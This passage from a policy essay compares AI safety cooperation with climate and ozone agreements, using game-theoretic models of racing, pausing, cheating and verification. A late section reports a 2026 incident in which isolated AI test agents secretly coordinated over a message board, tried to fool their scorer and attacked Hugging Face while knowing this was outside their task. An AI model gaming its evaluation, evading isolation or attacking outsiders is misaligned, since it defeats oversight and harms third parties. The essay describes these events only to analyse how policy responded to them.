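Whether leading producers would profit from a required switch depends on the rule. DuPont could hope to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs. An AI company with a cheap filter has a similar reason to support a law requiring filters. If its filter adds 1% to its computing costs and a rival's adds 23.7%, the law costs the rival $22.70 more per $100 of computing. The advantage would shrink as rivals copied the published method. Anthropic would also find it easier than most to obey a law requiring outside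 evaluators, because it already has them. Amodei says that critics accuse the company of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. DuPont's self-interest did not make the ozone treaty less effective, though, and a government that wants a rule can benefit from the support of a company that expects to profit from it.

A required pause is more like leaving oil in the ground than switching refrigerants, because a company has no replacement to sell while it waits. It could keep selling its existing models, and a company that is ahead might welcome a rule that held back its rivals. But AI companies would still lose the revenue they expected from better models, and the companies that sell them chips and computing power would lose revenue too.

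### How to tell whether costs rise with capability

If safety takes 5% of computing for today's models and 6% for models twice as capable, "cheap substitution" would still describe it well. If the share rose to 20% and then 80%, the strongest models would soon cost more to make safe than they were worth to their developers. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the cost of keeping risk at the same level from one generation of models to the next, because a developer could otherwise keep costs flat by accepting more risk.

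Current evidence does not clearly show that the drawbacks of safety training grow with model size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) studied how safety training leads models to refuse sensitive questions about culture. It found almost no relationship between model size and these refusals (a correlation of 0.17 across 17 models), though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. How developers had trained the model mattered more. The study also looked at questions about culture, which are very different from requests for help building a weapon.

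A steep rise in the burden of safety measures could show up first in the filters. As models learned more, filters would have to refuse more and more harmless requests to stop the same share of dangerous ones. The trouble with Fable 5's biology blocks hints at this, but Anthropic may just have set them too strictly at first. The fall in computing costs from 23.7% to about 1% suggests the opposite, at least for the part of the burden that engineers can reduce.

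Evidence on the cost of monitoring is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding models for correct answers to checkable problems can make their reasoning easier to monitor at no extra cost. But reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder tasks, and letting models reason longer in training sometimes improved performance but reduced the gain in monitorability. OpenAI found that this kind of training had not meaningfully harmed monitorability at the scale it was then using. If developers had to choose ever smaller and slower models to keep the reasoning readable, the monitorability tax would rise with capability.

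Delays would be the most direct sign that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Anthropic put off its next model because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. If it holds the following model to the same standard and needs six months instead of six weeks, restraint will account for a growing share of the cost of safety.

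## Whether states would free-ride on AI safety

Most of the damage from a country's emissions falls abroad, but a severe AI accident could ruin the state that caused it. That risk would give states their own reason to be careful, and perhaps even to accept the long delays that the strongest systems may require. The reason is weaker if a state expects to gain a lot by going ahead or thinks disaster is unlikely.

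### Two developers and a shared catastrophe

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two states are each building a very powerful AI system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both. If neither stops, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one stops, it is 10%, and if both stop, it is zero.

Suppose the catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 100, and call what a state gives up by stopping "the prize". If its rival is still racing, a state that stops lowers the risk by nine percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by 9. If its rival has stopped, the reduction is 10.

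| Prize given up by stopping | The state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 9 | Stop, whatever the rival does |
| 9 to 10 | Stop only if the rival stops |
| More than 10 | Race, whatever the rival does |

With a prize of 12, both states race. Each gains 12 but faces an expected loss of 19, so each ends up 7 worse off than if both had stopped. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and it remains one until the prize reaches 19. Above 19, each state prefers both racing to both stopping.

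This example still involves free riding. If the rest of the world would also lose 200 in the catastrophe, a state that stops after its rival has stopped reduces the world's expected loss by 40 but counts only the reduction of 10 in its own. AI is like carbon dioxide in that respect, except that a state's own share of the loss may be large enough to outweigh the prize.

A state's beliefs about the risk therefore matter a good deal. If it puts the risk from its own system at *p* and the risk from its rival's at *q*, it should stop while the rival races only if

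*p*(1 − *q*) × loss > prize

A government that accepts the 10% figure for both systems would stop, giving up a prize of 5. One that thinks its own engineers have cut their risk to 2% expects to save only 1.8 by stopping, so it races. Each side may well believe its own system is safer. A fatalistic government would also race, because if it thinks the rival's system is 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, it expects to save only 1 by stopping its own system with a 10% risk.

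Greater danger on both sides can help states cooperate. If each system had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, a state would avoid an expected loss of 25 by stopping alone and 50 by stopping after its rival had stopped. For any prize between 25 and 50, each would stop if it could count on the other to stop, which makes the problem a coordination game. In Barrett's climate model, greater harm did not enlarge treaties, because countries then made costlier cuts. Here, the prize a state gives up by stopping stays the same.

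### Free riding and racing for advantage

A free rider wants others to provide safety, while a state racing for advantage wants to get ahead of its rival and would see the rival's restraint as a chance to do so.

Suppose the prize of 12 comes at the rival's expense, so that a state racing alone gains 12 and the other loses 12. If both race, neither gets ahead and each faces the expected loss of 19. Each state is as tempted to race as before, but an agreement is now worth 19 to each instead of 7. A state that stops while its rival cheats also loses more, 22 instead of 10. Rivals therefore gain more from an agreement than free riders do, and lose more if the other side breaks it.

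*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues involving Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes two reasons for underinvestment in AI safety. Companies and states may underinvest because they can benefit from others' safety work. States may also hold back for fear that competitors will spend the same resources on offensive AI. This fear of competitors can even stop a state from sharing safety research that a free-riding rival would gladly use, because some methods that make a system more reliable also make it more capable.

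The report also distinguishes three ways efforts can combine. Some goods depend on everyone's total effort, as the climate does. Others depend on the least careful participant, as when one unsafe developer could endanger everyone. A third kind needs only one success, such as a method for proving that a system is safe, which everyone could then use. One large state might pay for such a method by itself, because its own benefit could exceed the whole cost.

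Each careless developer that stops reduces the total risk by more than the one before it. If ten developers each carry an independent 10% risk, the total risk is 65%. The first to stop lowers it by about four percentage points, and the last removes the remaining ten. Smallpox eradication was similar in that the last country to act did the most good. But that country gained nothing by keeping the disease, whereas the last AI developer still racing might expect to win everything.

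### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be ruinous for both states. A state that pauses may still win, and its own system is completely safe.

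The result depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely. The paper's formulas give these ranges for two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win.

| Loss from an uncontrolled system, as a multiple of the prize | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
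| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If the uncertainty doubles, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide the contest. They also fall if the loser shares in the benefits of the winner's AI. Unequal rivals may pause at different points. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both pause, it will pause even against a racing rival once the loss is about equal to the prize. The laggard will not join it in pausing until the loss is about 3.7 times the prize, since racing is its best chance of catching up.

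Under the model, a government that accepts the 15% risk should pause, because human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as losing a race. Roussel and colleagues base that 15% on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thought the risk was 1.5% and racing gave the same head start, the boundaries would rise to about 25 and 113. A state that would otherwise pause alone can therefore choose to race if it doubts the danger.

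The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that climate change gradually becomes a coordination game as the damage mounts, while the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, remains a prisoners' dilemma. The first to build AGI might gain a permanent lead, others may have no later chance to punish it, and rivals cannot see each other's safety failures. The post concedes that the dilemma lasts only as long as governments believe they can race and keep control of what they build. It is too hopeful about climate change, because small countries would have little reason to cut emissions deeply even if the damage were very high.

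### What could hold an agreement together

A state that prefers a joint pause to a race may still be tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of security features built into AI chips, give a simple test. Let the value of keeping an agreement be 1, the value of winning a race be *U*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe be *d*, and the chance that the first to cheat would win be *w*. Cheating does not pay if

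*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state should keep the agreement unless cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56%. Inspectors can therefore strengthen the agreement by detecting violations before the cheat has built much of a lead. The formula treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than to an AI system, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than the formula implies.

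Companies might also hold each other back without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may apply to the United States and China.

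A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research, the firms cannot hold capability to the pace of safety indefinitely, because each would do better by racing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of what the other firm does is no longer worthwhile. Between these boundaries, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up much less by waiting for safety research.

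Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, the rival can build a lead in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is intermediate, restraint survives only if the delay in learning about a rival's progress is short. When risk is high, restraint survives any delay, because a firm that raced ahead would endanger its own profits.

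Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep up a verified pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. In the worked example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause before monitoring costs, 3.2 from cheating if the other doesn't respond, and 1 from an open race. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race, so inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it to make cheating no better than pausing (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

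Inspectors have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on, because the growing stock of chips would let a secret programme advance faster, and the follower could overtake the leader sooner. Quicker detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. On Gan's figures, the two countries need at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Is the agreement still worthwhile? |
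|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost would prevent it from starting. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

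Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The test is also strict, since the leader counts as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the same model, a leader that waited for the full 36 months of the planned pause would still reach the most advanced stage first. The time available to catch cheating shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. A pause that also froze their computing power would remove that problem, though inspectors would have to verify the freeze.

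The two models give different results when the danger is extreme. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk favours restraint. In Gan's scenario with a 75% chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to race is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower until safety research has made a race more survivable, about six months into the pause. Barrett saw the same weakness in threats to abandon a climate treaty. The results differ because of how much risk a state takes by racing alone. If racing alone is nearly as dangerous as racing together, a state has good reason not to cheat even if nobody would retaliate, but a state that cheats can count on its rival to hold back if most of the danger comes from both racing at once.

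### The Hugging Face break-in and the response

An incident in July 2026 made one kind of AI danger much clearer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had made contact through an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

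Few climate disasters have such a clear cause. The investigators could follow the attack message by message and read the agents' reasoning. Legal action came quickly. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena demanding answers from OpenAI. California sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

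California also says in its complaint that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, governments still know much less about the danger than the developer does.

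National and international action has been weaker. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

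Free riding and unclear harm could both explain this response. California can sue a company under its own laws without waiting for China, but a national limit on AI development might help a rival. The size of the larger danger also remained in dispute, because the break-in showed that agents can attack outsiders on their own initiative but did not show that a more capable group would cause a catastrophe. Five months is also a short test, since more than two years passed between the report of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol.

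Over the longer term, too, concern about AI has produced declarations and new institutions more readily than restraint, much as concern about the climate did in the early years of climate diplomacy. Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But the institutes study AI systems without limiting them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

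### Access to chips and markets

An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's trade ban by denying advanced chips to countries that don't join, or by closing members' markets to AI products that have not passed a safety test.

A smaller penalty is enough to make a state stop when the danger is clearer to its government. In the two-developer illustration, a state with a prize of 12 saves 9 or 10 by stopping, so a penalty worth more than 3 would persuade it to stop whatever its rival did. A state that put its own risk at 2% would save only 1.8 and would need a penalty of more than 10.2.

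Chips are the more promising tool, because training the strongest models takes so many of them. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting them with a tamper-resistant processor that could report how the chip was used or block forbidden work. If the parties did not renew the processor's rules, they would expire, and the chip might then run ordinary programs but not advanced AI research. A state that left the agreement would therefore lose something valuable without anyone imposing sanctions. But the arrangement would not cover older chips, and a state that secretly bypassed the restrictions could gain a large lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

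Denying chips may also slow a rival only a little. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so better protection of research secrets would slow the follower more. Neither figure accounts for the follower building its own chip industry in response.

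Closing markets would resemble the port rules for oil tankers. It could work well against a company that wants foreign customers, but it would do little about a system that its developer or a government keeps for itself. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on such a system, an internal OpenAI model.

Whether a penalty persuades a country to join also depends on the penalty's purpose. The ozone treaty's trade ban ended for any country that joined. When the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, it aimed to preserve its own lead and did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for safety commitments. China would have reason to see a new chip ban as another attempt to keep it behind unless members clearly promised to end the ban when China joined. Even then, a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might accept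 several years of lost trade. Rewards could help where penalties fail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leading country sees no reason to join, the country behind could offer it concessions.

### Whether anyone could know the danger point

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly how capable their systems can become before safety research falls behind, which real developers do not know. Gan's model has no such threshold, because risk rises gradually with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows.

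States could choose a limit instead. Aarne and Petrie describe a rule that would ban all computing jobs above a certain size except those known to be safe. Inspectors could check such a limit, but it would become too loose as better methods let developers get the same capability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years an unchanged limit would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed eight times the limit.

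A computing limit would therefore be more like the 2°C goal than a natural threshold. It would give states something definite to agree on, but exceeding it slightly would not bring certain disaster, so the limit alone would not remove the temptation to cheat. Cooperation usually collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's games when players did not know the threshold, but by their formula a large enough loss could offset that uncertainty. Governments that expected such a loss might hold back without knowing the danger point. The July break-in may have made such a loss easier to imagine, but it did not show how much more capable the agents would have to be to cause it.
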